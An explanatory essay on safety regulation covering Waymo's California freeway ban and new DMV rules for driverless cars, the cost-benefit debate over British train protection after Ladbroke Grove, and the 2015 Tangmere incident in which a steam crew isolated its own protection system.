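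The new software recognizes the zones better and gives them more weight. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one, because a mild response suits weak evidence. Waymo began returning cars to the freeways on June 25 and had updated every affected vehicle by June 29.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) noted that the November 5 incursion happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. The software update had also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and police also slow traffic elsewhere.

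In the November 6 incident, officers were conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the Waymo car to force it to slow down. A human driver would probably have understood the patrol cars without any further signal, but the officer could get the driverless car to comply only by blocking its path.

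On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, calling them an "imminent hazard". Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. The California restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems. Neither the DMV nor Waymo had announced an end to it by early December 2026.

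### Who may command a driverless car

California adopted new rules for driverless cars on April 28, 2026. The provisions on emergency services in the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* took effect on July 1. They cover light vehicles that can drive without a person on board, and they give police, firefighters and dispatchers several ways to reach the company.

A company must staff an emergency telephone line whenever its cars are on the road and answer calls within 30 seconds. An official near a car must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through a voice link in the vehicle. The staff must know the car's situation and be able to immobilize it, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If the car has an override system, police and firefighters must be able to use it themselves, and the company must train them to do so.

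Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits by electronic message. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. That deadline applies only to the company's order, so the cars may take longer to leave. During the blackout, a car waiting at a dark signal for an agent's answer might have received such an order but been unable to follow it.

The 30-second limit would have helped dispatchers greatly in December, when their calls lasted five minutes on average. But the emergency provisions set no time limit for answering the cars' own requests, and cars waiting for answers filled the intersections. Companies must also have a redundant communications network and describe what their cars do when the link fails. Each company decides how many agents it needs for a surge.

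A car traveling on a freeway at 105 km/h covers about 870 meters in the 30 seconds allowed for someone to answer the telephone, and an officer cannot use the voice link of a car that is driving away. The rules give officials much better control over a car that has stopped where it should not than over one that will not stop.

A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law may now issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent because the car endangered someone. The section on these notices sets no fine, so the pressure on the company comes from what the DMV may do with the information.

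The DMV can now restrict a permit without suspending it. It may reduce the fleet, the hours or the area of operation, exclude a type of road, or require a person in the car. If it finds an imminent hazard, the restriction applies at once, and a company that asks for a hearing must comply in the meantime. The January draft of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could be completed. The department can therefore act before anyone is hurt, and nobody had been hurt in November.

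The same draft requires companies to report vehicle immobilizations every quarter. It defines an immobilization as a stop in a travel lane that ends only when a human drives the car or retrieves it. More than 96 percent of the long stops during the blackout would not count under that definition, because the cars eventually drove on. The utilities commission has a separate measure that includes them, but Waymo treats that data as confidential and released the December totals voluntarily. San Francisco still does not know where the cars stopped or for how long.

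### What an average can show

Waymo's main defense is its crash record. Waymo calculated that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November 2026. If human drivers would have had 1,000 such crashes over that distance, a fleet-wide failure would have to do as much harm as 820 injury crashes to cancel the difference.

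Waymo made the comparison itself and has an interest in the result. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) draws on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. But its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year because it put more cars on the road. A city's emergency services have to deal with the total number of accidents, even if the falling rate is good for each passenger.

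The record is good evidence about ordinary crashes, because 270 million miles include many chances to hit another car or a pedestrian, but they include very few citywide emergencies. If a fleet had come through five independent emergencies without serious harm, the chance of serious harm in the sixth could still be as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, no matter how many miles the fleet had driven on normal days.

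Failures that share a cause are also easy to overlook in an average over miles. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but Waymo's cars run the same software, and seven of them made the mistake on a single day in May. The average also counts only crashes, so it leaves out a patient whose ambulance comes 40 minutes late and the road workers whom the three cars near Burlingame missed.

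The crash record is therefore a strong argument for keeping the cars on city streets, where they still provide more than half a million rides a week and where human drivers in their place would probably injure more people. But it does little to justify reopening the freeways before Waymo has shown that the cars can recognize a closure. The DMV's order follows this distinction. Koopman, quoted in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), welcomed the order as firmer than regulators' earlier actions.

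To estimate the risk of another backlog, it would help to know how often cars ask for help and how many requests the staff can answer at the busiest times. Senator Markey's office asked Waymo and six other companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say.

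## Ladbroke Grove 1999: how cost limited the duty to fit automatic train protection

Shortly after 8 a.m. on October 5, 1999, a commuter train leaving London's Paddington station passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and hit an express from Cheltenham almost head-on. The trains collided at a combined speed of about 210 km/h, and spilled diesel caught fire. Thirty-one people died, including both drivers, and more than 400 were injured.

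Full automatic train protection (ATP) would have stopped the commuter train before it reached the express. British Rail had tested ATP on the same main line, but in 1995 the government decided not to extend it across the network because it cost too much for the number of lives it would save. Unlike the cars in the road cases, which had safety systems with limits on what they did, the commuter train had no ATP, because British law required railways to reduce risk only so far as was "reasonably practicable".

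### What "reasonably practicable" means

The test comes from coal mining. The Coal Mines Act of 1911 made owners responsible for securing the roof and sides of underground roads. As CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains, an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the failure. In the 1949 case itself, which concerned a miner's death, Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant next to the sacrifice. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which covers the railways, also uses the phrase "reasonably practicable".

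To turn this into a calculation, analysts need a value for each death prevented. They usually derive one from what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk. If a million people would each pay £1.59 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, together they would pay £1.59 million to prevent one expected death. That was the official British value in 2009. If C is the cost of a measure and B the value of the harm it prevents, the employer must adopt the measure unless

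C > gB,

where g is greater than 1 and stands for gross disproportion. Asquith did not say how large g should be.

The economist Andrew Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, argues that g has outlived its purpose. The miner's widow received £984 in compensation, or about £27,000 in 2009 money. When a death was valued so low, it made sense to require much more spending than that value alone would justify. By 2009 the value was about 60 times higher, but the legal wording had not changed. Britain's rail regulator replied that Parliament would have chosen other words in 1974 if it had wanted another test. Evans can only suppose that the judges had the widow's compensation in mind. Even if they did not, a large g involves double counting if the value of a death already reflects everything people would pay to avoid it, because it makes them pay more than that.

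### The cost of full protection

The campaign for ATP gained force from the Clapham Junction crash of December 1988, which killed 35 people, although ATP could not have prevented it. Faulty wiring had caused a wrong-side failure in the signaling. *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), a paper by the British regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), acknowledges in discussing Clapham that ATP protects against drivers who miss a signal or go too fast. The inquiry under Anthony Hidden nevertheless recommended that British Rail install ATP on a large part of its network within five years, giving priority to the busiest lines.

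Automatic train protection (ATP) continuously compares a train's speed with the speed that the track and signals ahead allow, and brakes the train if it exceeds that speed. Trials on the Chiltern and Great Western lines showed that it worked. In 1994 British Rail put the net cost of a national system at about £759 million over 20 years, according to Hansard (1996), the record of Parliament. The risk management magazine StrategicRISK reports that British Rail expected ATP to save about 50 lives, at roughly £14 million each. The accepted value of preventing a death was then about £2 million on the railways and £700,000 on the roads.

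Readers can check the £14 million using Evans's figures, which discount future amounts to 1994. ATP would have cost £482 million and prevented £25 million worth of deaths and injuries and £32 million worth of damage and disruption. Evans valued each death at £784,000, so the £25 million corresponds to about 32 deaths, with injuries counted as fractions of a death. Subtracting the avoided damage and disruption from the cost leaves £450 million, or about £14 million per death.

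The cost was therefore about 8.5 times the total benefit, and ATP was required only if g was higher than that. The Health and Safety Executive, then the regulator, advised that by its usual criteria ATP was not reasonably practicable.

Several of the inputs were open to challenge. The calculation discounted future benefits at 8 percent a year, which roughly halves the value of benefits spread evenly over 20 years. It also left out catastrophes because British Rail had found no accepted way to include them. *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004), which grew out of work for the later public inquiry, gives a severity distribution for 480 accidents. The three worst account for 29 percent of the casualties, so leaving out accidents of that size would understate the harm by about that share.

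If British Rail had corrected for both and valued each death at £2 million, the benefits would have come to about £240 million, still only half the cost. Evans also thinks the cost estimate was too low. The decision against a national system would therefore still have been justified under much more generous assumptions.

It is less well supported for the line out of Paddington. Riddington and colleagues simulated 25 years of accidents between Paddington and Didcot 1,000 times, drawing their number and severity at random. In the scenario they considered most likely, ATP was worth its cost in 48 percent of runs, with an average net gain of £10.8 million. Under less favorable assumptions, including an 8 percent discount rate and a value of £1 million per life, it was worth its cost in only 10 percent of runs, with an average net loss of £6.4 million.

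The paper's choice of inputs mattered more than its use of simulation, which it presents as an improvement on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Ordinary analysis would also have found the average gain if it had included the rare disasters. The paper's focus on one busy route also mattered, because a national average includes many quiet lines where ATP would prevent very little.

In 1995 the transport minister, Brian Mawhinney, rejected ATP for the whole network but accepted that it might be justified on parts of it (Hansard, 1995). He noted that accidents of the kind ATP prevents caused only about 3 percent of deaths and injuries on the railway, excluding trespassers and suicides. Engineers were meanwhile working on cheaper devices, including an improvement to the existing warning system that would brake a train approaching a red signal too fast.

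In 1998 the consultants W. S. Atkins assessed ATP for Thames Trains, the company that ran the commuter train. Riddington and colleagues report that earlier studies of the route found ATP was not worth the investment. Evidently the company could decline to fit it without going against the expert advice of the time.

### How TPWS works

The cheaper device became the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It supplements an older system that sounds a horn in the cab when the signal ahead is yellow or red. In that older system, the train brakes automatically unless the driver presses a button within two or three seconds. But a driver who presses the button out of habit prevents the braking and can pass a red signal.

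TPWS does not depend on that button. It uses two kinds of sensors between the rails, described in *Signal passed at danger and subsequent near miss at Didcot North junction* (2008), a report by RAIB, Britain's rail accident investigators. A train stop sensor at the signal triggers the emergency brake if a train passes over it while the signal is red. A pair of loops before the signal checks the train's speed. At Didcot the loops were 18.4 meters apart, and the system braked a passenger train if it covered that distance in less than about a second, which meant it was going faster than 67 km/h.

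The system does not check the speed between these points. The second loop was 275 meters before the signal and the junction was 201 meters beyond it, so a train had 476 meters to stop. At 113 km/h, the limit on that line, it would need to brake at about 0.11 g. At 160 km/h it would need 0.21 g, about twice what a typical passenger train achieves. Because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, a layout that works at moderate speeds can fail badly on a fast line.

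On August 22, 2007, an express train passed a red signal at Didcot. TPWS worked correctly, but the express stopped on the conflicting line, which another train had just cleared. The express's brakes met the railway's standard but were weaker than the designers of the TPWS layout had assumed. Network Rail, which owns the track, had not yet installed the stronger version of TPWS that its own risk assessments supported.

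TPWS also covers only selected signals. According to the signaling guide *Train Protection & Warning System (TPWS)*, these signals are chosen mainly to prevent head-on and side-on collisions, and do not normally protect against rear-end ones.

TPWS would very probably have been enough at Ladbroke Grove. The commuter train passed the red signal less than 550 meters before the path of the express. Even from 80 km/h, about its speed at the collision, braking at a modest 0.1 g would have stopped it in about 250 meters.

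### Better value, but still too expensive

Riddington and colleagues report that Railtrack, which then owned the network, expected TPWS to prevent about 65 percent of accidents caused by trains passing red signals, at about 20 percent of the cost of ATP. By these proportions, TPWS would cost about £4.3 million per life saved, compared with £14 million for ATP.

The same proportions make ATP very hard to justify once TPWS is installed, because TPWS already prevents most of the accidents. Moving from TPWS to ATP would add the remaining 80 percent of the cost to prevent the remaining 35 percent of the accidents, at about £32 million per life saved.

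TPWS turned out to cost far more than a fifth of the ATP estimate. Evans puts the cost at £550 million and the safety benefit at £99 million, or 18 pence of benefit for each pound spent. Subtracting the value of avoided damage from the cost, as before, gives about £11 million per death prevented. That is nearly nine times the official value of preventing a death used in that calculation, so the cheaper system was also poor value by the usual test.

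The government made TPWS compulsory without settling whether it was reasonably practicable. Ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on August 10, 1999 (Hansard, 2000), eight weeks before the Ladbroke Grove crash, so the choice of TPWS was not a reaction to that disaster. It did follow the Southall crash of 1997, in which an express with its warning system switched off passed a red signal and seven people died.

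### What the inquiries recommended

Lord Cullen's public inquiry into Ladbroke Grove found that the signal was hard to see properly and that the driver, who had qualified less than two weeks earlier, had not received adequate training. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. Railtrack knew about these incidents but had not dealt effectively with the problem.

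Cullen and John Uff, who had investigated Southall, then held a joint inquiry into train protection. Their 2001 report identified weaknesses in TPWS but said its installation should continue, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Rail inquiry*. Installation was due to finish by the end of 2003, while full protection would take much longer. TPWS offered immediate benefits at a fraction of the cost of full protection. The inquiry intended it as a stopgap for no more than ten years.

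For the longer term, the inquiry wanted more protection than the calculation supported. Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reports that the inquiry wanted full protection by 2008 on all routes where trains exceed 160 km/h. Trains would use the European system ERTMS, which combines ATP with signaling in the cab. Cullen also cited a value of £3.22 million per passenger's life, compared with the £1.34 million Railtrack had suggested.

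Even the higher value would not have justified Cullen's timetable. In 2002 the industry put the timetable's cost at £75 million per life saved, largely because TPWS would already have prevented most of the accidents. It also argued that the faster program would cause deaths by shifting passengers from rail to road. A review published as HSE's *Train Protection* agreed that the timetable was inappropriate but found many weaknesses in the industry's economic analysis.

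The claim about the roads was probably exaggerated. Evans and a colleague later studied a generic safety system similar to ATP, paid for through higher fares. They found that some passengers would switch to cars, but the effect on total safety would be small.

The government accepted the slower program, under which railways would generally install ERTMS when they built, upgraded or renewed a line. This makes economic sense because adding ATP to signaling that still works is especially expensive. As a result, Britain had ATP on only 4.2 percent of its track in 2009, compared with 47 percent in France and 90 percent in Germany.

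### The risk after TPWS

ORR estimates that TPWS removed about 85 percent of the risk from trains passing red signals on the main lines. A document published by Railway Gazette gives a figure of 60 percent, but this also covers speeding and collisions with the buffers at the end of a line. ORR also reports that no incident of a train passing a red signal has killed anyone on the main lines since the 1999 regulations came into force.

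The 85 percent is an estimate of risk, and the number of red signals that drivers pass would be a poor check on it, because TPWS mainly affects what happens after a driver has made the mistake. These incidents had already fallen from 771 in 1994/95 to 596 in 1999/2000, before the system was widely installed (Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*). Better training and signal placement may also have helped, so TPWS may not be the only reason for the absence of deaths. Still, nothing in the record suggests that choosing the less complete system led to deaths on the main lines.

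Some risk remains at signals without TPWS. Drivers can also reset the equipment after it stops the train and continue without permission, although newer versions make this less likely. On older equipment, the driver gets no warning if the train's sensor stops working.

TPWS was meant to last until 2009, but ORR expects the railway to need it for many more years. A newer edition of ORR's *Command, control and signalling* lists speeding among the main remaining dangers and says that faster modern trains can expose the limits of old protection systems. ORR's *Train protection systems* says that TPWS is the legal minimum and that companies must install the higher level of protection where it is reasonably practicable, which British law still judges by the 1949 test.

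### The American mandate

American regulators also long rejected full train protection, known in the United States as positive train control (PTC), as poor value. Two crashes increased political support for it. Nine people died at Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005. On September 12, 2008, 25 people died at Chatsworth, California, when a commuter train passed a red signal and hit a freight train. The commuter train's engineer had been sending text messages. Within weeks Congress required PTC on main lines that carry passengers or certain highly toxic cargoes.

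Congress extended the original deadline of the end of 2015, and by the end of 2020 railroads had PTC working on all of the roughly 57,500 miles the law covered.

| | British ATP | British TPWS | American PTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £482 million | £550 million | $13,205 million |
| Deaths and injuries prevented | £25 million | £59 million | $473 million |
| Damage and disruption prevented | £32 million | £40 million | $201 million |
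| Safety benefit per unit of cost | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Value of preventing one death | £0.784 million | £1.25 million | $6 million |
| Net cost per death prevented | £14 million | £11 million | $165 million |

*Evans's figures, each over 20 years. The last row follows from the others and counts injuries as fractions of a death. The TPWS figures are not discounted, which makes that system look somewhat better in comparison.*

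The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that PTC would have had to prevent more than 100 deaths a year, or about four crashes as deadly as Chatsworth, to justify its cost on safety grounds. Accidents of all kinds killed an average of only 33 railroad passengers and employees a year in the 2000s. The agency wrote that Congress had "in effect set its own value on PTC" and ordered it regardless of the usual rules.

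### Whether a disaster should overrule the calculation

A disaster can show that risk was underestimated, but only a very large error would reverse results like these. British Rail's estimate that ATP would save 50 lives over 20 years works out at 2.5 a year, or about 12 from 1995 to 1999. Southall and Ladbroke Grove killed 38 people in that period, about three times as many. If those years were typical, ATP would have cost a little under £5 million per life saved, still more than twice the £2 million accepted at the time. They were probably not typical, because one crash accounts for most of the deaths.

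At £700,000 per life saved, spending the £750 million on road safety instead would have prevented more than 1,000 deaths, twenty times as many as ATP. This comparison assumes that the government would have moved the money to the roads and that enough projects were available at that price, neither of which was guaranteed.

Riddington and colleagues defend spending more to prevent train crashes because people especially dislike disasters and risks they cannot control, and a passenger can do nothing about a driver who misses a signal. Evans cites three large British studies of such preferences. None found reason to place a higher value on preventing a death because it occurred in a large accident, and the second found that people valued preventing rail and road deaths about equally, even after Ladbroke Grove. These studies are better evidence of what people would pay for safety than public anger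 after a crash.

Elected representatives are still entitled to buy more safety than a survey would justify, and Congress knew that PTC would cost far more than its measured benefits were worth. The objection is that they decide with 25 identifiable victims in mind and overlook the people, whom nobody can name, that the same $13 billion might have saved elsewhere. A rule that every preventable accident must be prevented also overlooks those people, because it ignores cost.

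The Ladbroke Grove crash is much stronger evidence that the signal was poorly managed than that ATP should have been fitted across the network. Eight drivers had made mistakes at that signal, a warning that a national average could not capture, and moving the signal or changing the track layout would have cost a tiny fraction of £750 million. The government had also known since 1995 that a cheaper braking system was feasible, but the railway did not install it across the network until 2002 and 2003. Rejecting national ATP was defensible, but leaving that signal without automatic protection for so long afterward is much harder to defend.

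## The steam train Tangmere, 2015: a crew that shut off its own train protection

On March 7, 2015, the steam locomotive Tangmere was hauling a charter train from Bristol to Southend when it passed a red signal at Wootton Bassett Junction in Wiltshire and stopped across the tracks. It hit nothing, and no one on board was hurt.

Tangmere dates from 1947, but it carried TPWS, Britain's cheaper substitute for full automatic train protection. TPWS detected that the train was approaching the signal too fast and triggered a brake command. This had no effect because, a little over a minute earlier, the crew had opened a valve that cut the system off from the brakes. RAIB's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016) reconstructs the incident from the locomotive's data recorder and the accounts of those involved.

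### Four ways past the brakes

British trains combine TPWS with the older warning horn, the Automatic Warning System (AWS). AWS also sounds before some speed restrictions, and it brakes the train if the driver does not press a button in time. The table lists the ways a driver can get past the two systems, from mildest to strongest. The limits shown in the table come from the Wootton Bassett report and RAIB's *Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey* (2007).

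| Step | What it cancels | British limits |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging a warning | The braking that would follow the horn | 2 to 2.7 seconds to respond, depending on the train; no permission needed |
| Resetting after the brakes come on | That brake application | Braking lasts until 59 seconds after the driver acknowledges it; the driver must stop and call the signaler |
| Overriding TPWS at a red signal | The automatic stop at that signal | One signal or 60 seconds, whichever ends first; needs the signaler's permission |
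| Isolating the equipment | All later braking by that equipment | No time limit; only for a defect or where the equipment cannot work on that track; the driver must first stop and call the signaler |

The equipment enforces the time limits, but only the rule book requires the driver to ask for permission, so a driver who has called nobody can still release the brakes and drive on after 59 seconds. Before TPWS arrived in the early 2000s, a driver could cancel AWS braking at any moment and did not have to stop or report it. Drivers have been required to do both since 2008. Tangmere's driver had qualified on diesel trains in 1976, so for most of his career he had been free to cancel AWS braking at once.

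The European Train Control System (ETCS) limits both the speed and the duration of an override. Under the default settings, which each country can change, the driver can select an override only when the train is stationary, and it then lasts for 60 seconds or 200 meters, at no more than 30 km/h. A driver who passes the end of the permitted route without an override triggers the emergency brake, and the train must stop before the driver can acknowledge this and seek new permission. For routine prompts, such as a change in the level of supervision, the driver has five seconds to respond before the brakes come on. Isolating ETCS disconnects it from the brakes, and each railway's operating rules then determine how the train may continue.

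Tangmere approached the red signal at 85 km/h with no working protection. The American rules on positive train control, issued in 2010, leave warning times and resets largely to each railroad's approved system, but they limit the speed of a train that loses its protection during a trip. Where there are no lineside signals, the train must run slowly enough to stop within half the distance the crew can see, and never above 20 mph (32 km/h). On lines with signals, it may run at up to 40 mph (64 km/h) until the crew can report the failure.

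### The approach to the junction

The driver had worked on the railway for more than 50 years. Condensation and the locomotive's exhaust were blocking his view through the windshield, so he drove with his head out of the side window. At about 5:24 p.m., with the train traveling at 95 km/h, the horn sounded for a temporary speed restriction. He took 4.1 seconds to press the button, 1.4 seconds too long, so the brakes came on.

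The restriction was 137 km/h. Tangmere's train was going much slower and was not allowed to exceed 121 km/h, so the driver only had to press the button. AWS had worked as designed, but for this train the braking had the same effect as a false activation.

The driver indicated to the fireman, who was shoveling coal, that the warning system had applied the brakes. The fireman crossed the cab and opened the AWS isolating cock, a valve near the floor. Opening it locks another valve in place, so neither AWS nor TPWS can apply the brakes. The braking had lasted 12 seconds and slowed the train by 13 km/h.

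During those 12 seconds the horn sounded again, this time for a yellow signal, which meant that the next signal was likely to be red. The driver pressed the button within half a second, but he thought he had received only one warning. He never saw the yellow signal because he was concentrating on trying to release the brakes. A misplaced sign may have added to the confusion. Track workers had put the speed restriction board between the signal and the magnet that triggers the signal's warning, which the rules forbid, so the driver saw a speed board just as he received the warning for the signal.

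The red signal was about 2,000 meters farther on. TPWS checked the train's speed twice on the approach. The train passed the first sensor below the set speed. It passed the second, about 350 meters before the signal, at 85 km/h, where the limit was 72. This triggered the brake command, which had no effect because the valve was open. The driver saw the red signal and braked when he was at most 230 meters from it. The train stopped about 550 meters beyond the signal.

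An express from Swansea to London had gone through the junction about 44 seconds before Tangmere passed the signal. At the braking rate RAIB estimated, Tangmere needed roughly another half minute to reach the track the express had used, so the trains missed each other by more than a minute, a gap the crew had done nothing to create.

### What the open valve cost

The braking that the crew canceled would have prevented the incident. Braking at about 0.036 g, the rate it achieved later, the train would have stopped from 95 km/h in roughly a kilometer, more than a kilometer short of the red signal. The driver would then have had to call the signaler before going on.

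TPWS would have helped much less. RAIB calculated that if the brakes had come on at the second sensor, the train would have stopped about 420 meters beyond the signal, still inside the junction but some 50 meters short of the line from Swansea. A working system would therefore have ruled out a collision with the express. But a train that passed the sensor slightly faster, with brakes that only just met the minimum standard, would have stopped across the Swansea line even with TPWS working.

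This is because steam trains brake poorly. The inquiry that assessed TPWS in 2001 treated a braking rate of 0.12 g as typical of modern trains, more than three times the rate of Tangmere's train. The line also had full automatic train protection, but the locomotive was not required to carry the equipment and did not have it.

After the train had stopped, the driver told the signaler that the yellow signal had been green. While the driver was on the radio, the fireman closed the valve again. The signaler at first treated the incident as a signal fault, but tests later found nothing wrong with the signal.

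### How isolation became normal on Tangmere

Tangmere's crews used a bypass valve as an override. They wanted to release the brakes once, but the valve had no timer, and on March 7 it stayed open until after the train had passed the red signal. RAIB concluded that using the valve this way had almost certainly become accepted practice among some of the locomotive's crews.

The practice began with drivers missing warnings. The horn produced 90 to 95 decibels at a distance of one meter, and the noise in the cab of a similar locomotive measured up to 91 decibels. An industry guide recommends that an alarm be 15 to 25 decibels louder than its surroundings. The engineers who fitted the horn knew it might be too quiet, so they added a flashing orange light. But a driver leaning out of the window could not see the light, and its flashes could blend with the glow of the fire. The assessor who checked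 the design wrote that the horn was not loud enough under certain driving conditions, but still certified that it met the standard.

A louder horn would have broken another part of that standard, which capped the volume at 95 decibels. The version that came into force in June 2015 keeps the cap and also requires new horns to be at least 10 decibels louder than the noise in the cab. In a 91-decibel cab, a new horn would have to reach at least 101 decibels, which is over the cap.

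If the driver missed a warning, the brakes would stay on for at least 59 seconds. A heavy steam train is slow to get moving again, so the crew expected to delay the trains behind. Crews knew of earlier cases in which AWS had stopped a steam train and caused long delays. Opening the valve avoided such delays and, as far as the crew could tell, had little downside. Neither the driver nor the fireman fully understood that it also disabled TPWS, and the controls did not show this, because the horn and lights worked as usual when only that valve was open.

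The crews' accounts of how often this happened differ widely. Some denied it was accepted practice, and others put it anywhere from two or three times over several years to almost every journey. Recordings survived from only three earlier days of main-line running, all in passenger service. On two of those days crews used the valve to cancel braking, three times in all, and on one they also ran briefly with both systems fully isolated. Three days are too few to give a rate, and nobody knows why the company had saved those recordings. On March 7 itself, crews opened the valve three times, twice at walking pace in and around the depot and then once on the main line, when the fireman opened it.

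The operator, West Coast Railways, had several safeguards that should have revealed the habit.

- The maintenance instructions required a seal on the valve, so that a broken seal would show that somebody had opened it. An examiner said he had fitted one before the trip, but nobody recorded the numbers on the seals, and most of the crew members whom investigators asked had never seen one on the locomotive.
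- The data recorder had a channel for the valve, but it had not worked since at least April 2014. The company did not routinely check recordings in any case.
- A traction inspector, who supervises the crew from the cab, used to ride on every steam train. The company had ended this on the grounds that its crews were experienced.

The loss of the inspector mattered most. The standard required only that the driver be unable to reach the valve from the driving position, and on Tangmere the fireman could reach it in a few steps. The assessor had accepted the valve's location because an inspector would normally be on board and the valve would be sealed. By 2015 neither condition held, and nobody had reviewed the approval.

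### Southall, Purley and Greenford

On September 19, 1997, an express from Swansea crashed at Southall, in west London, after starting its journey with AWS isolated because of a fault. The train and the line also had full automatic train protection from a British Rail trial, but nobody had switched it on. With no horn to alert him, the driver missed two caution signals, passed a red signal and hit a freight train crossing the line. Seven people died and 139 were injured. The railway, rather than a crew trying to save time, had let a fast passenger train run without the protection, which the rule book now forbids.

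On August 18, 2006, a driver taking an empty freight train out of a yard at Purley, south of London, mistook the next platform's green signal for his own. TPWS stopped his train 35 meters past the red signal. He had experienced two false activations at Purley before and assumed that this was another. Without calling the signaler, he reset the equipment the quickest way, by removing and reinserting the key that controls the train's direction, which took about 30 seconds. He then drove on through points set for a passenger train that had just begun to pull out. The passenger driver had seen the danger and stopped. TPWS had been able to stop the freight train at the red signal only because its override has a time limit. The freight driver had pressed the override button while leaving the yard, and the override expired about a minute before he reached the signal.

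In the 2014 incident at Greenford, in west London, the equipment isolated itself. RAIB's *Unauthorised entry of a train onto a single line at Greenford* (2014) traces the failure to Paddington station, where the driver stopped about eight meters from the buffers instead of the usual two. This left the cab at the other end of the train above a live TPWS loop. When he started up that cab for the return trip, the constant signal from the loop caused the early version of the equipment to switch itself off. A yellow light flashed, but the brakes released normally. The driver believed that TPWS would still work, and his employer had not tested him on this since his first training in 2000. On March 20, 2014, he passed two red signals and ran about 1.7 km along a single line that a freight train was still using, until a radio message stopped him. This was in effect a wrong-side failure, because the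 equipment left the train free to move without protection when it could have kept the brakes on.

Engineers had already corrected this fault in a later version of the equipment, which fits in the same space and also prevents an immediate reset. The regulator, ORR, considered upgrading existing trains reasonably practicable, but in 2014 it was encouraging companies to do so rather than ordering them to.

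RAIB counted 22 cases like Purley since July 2001, in which a driver had reset TPWS and continued without authority. Drivers had done this after 8 percent of the last 50 TPWS interventions at signals. The industry's safety body, RSSB, estimated that the safety benefit lost through this practice equalled 13 percent of the remaining risk from passed red signals. It also found that drivers correctly reported only about a third of all TPWS braking. One reason was that drivers doubted the system's reliability, because it often braked trains approaching speed restrictions or the end of a platform when they saw no need for it.

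The industry responded partly by making the system intervene less. Network Rail applied to remove about 40 percent of the TPWS equipment at permanent speed restrictions and raised the trigger speed at many platform ends. This slightly reduced protection where less was at stake, so that drivers would take automatic braking at red signals more seriously. Nobody had made a comparable change for Tangmere, whose brakes applied fully if the driver missed a warning about a speed the train was not allowed to reach.

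### Seals, recordings and sanctions

Network Rail barred West Coast Railways from its tracks on April 1, 2015, and let the company back on May 7 after it promised changes. Examiners now recorded the number of each seal and checked it at the next inspection, and crews had to report at once if they broke one. The company also promised to check at least one recording per driver each year, and by October it had done so for all but six drivers. The recordings showed some late responses to warnings. Managers could compare these with the control room's logs to see whether the drivers had reported the braking that followed.

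Checking one recording per driver each year is more likely to reveal a shared habit than to catch an individual offender. If each recording covers one trip and a driver bypasses the system on one trip in 20, the check has a 5 percent chance of catching that driver. If all 29 steam drivers whom the company later kept on did the same, the chance of catching at least one would be about 77 percent. The checks would therefore probably have exposed the practice on Tangmere if it was as common as some witnesses believed.

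They did not prevent the next incident. On October 2, 2015, near Doncaster, TPWS stopped another of the company's steam locomotives, which was pushing a single coach. The crew would normally isolate TPWS for this maneuver to avoid false activations, but the driver had forgotten. While he was reporting this by radio with his back to the controls, the fireman reset the equipment by switching it off and on again, then released the brakes and set the train moving. The driver noticed and stopped the train. The brakes had been on for about 40 seconds, roughly 20 seconds less than the normal wait. The fireman said he knew it was wrong and had done it to save time.

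The driver had followed the rules this time and the braking was unnecessary, but the fireman could still undo it alone. A seal can't prevent that, because it only shows afterward that somebody has opened a valve. Under the standard of June 2015, cutting and restoring the power must no longer release the brakes. This requirement would have prevented the fireman's method from working, but it applies only to new and upgraded equipment.

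In November 2015 ORR banned the company from running steam trains until it had fitted them with an effective way to prevent such interference. In February 2016 ORR stopped all of the company's trains on the main line, citing among other things a chairman who overruled his own safety staff. It lifted the second ban on March 28, after the company had agreed to put inspectors back on most steam charters, create a safety committee with an independent chair and test cameras in the cabs. Of these measures, an inspector is the most likely to work when needed, because witnesses thought crews would have been unlikely to open the valve with one watching.

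ORR also prosecuted the company and the driver under the Health and Safety at Work Act. In June 2016 Swindon Crown Court fined West Coast Railways £200,000 and gave the driver a suspended prison sentence. The penalties gave operators a reason to check for bypasses, but they did not make the warning horn easier to hear, and drivers who cannot hear it will keep triggering the brakes.

Drivers have continued to reset protection without permission since then, and not only on steam trains. In June 2020, a Chiltern Railways passenger train passed a red signal near Chalfont & Latimer, northwest of London, and a mechanical device used on that line to stop trains applied the brakes. The driver reset it and drove on without authority, and the train stopped about 23 meters from a London Underground train. The near-collision brought that case to light. The bypasses on Tangmere's earlier trips had no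 such consequence, and investigators found them only because a few old recordings had survived.

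## Stopping the train as the safe default: tunnel fires and the Cambrian line failure

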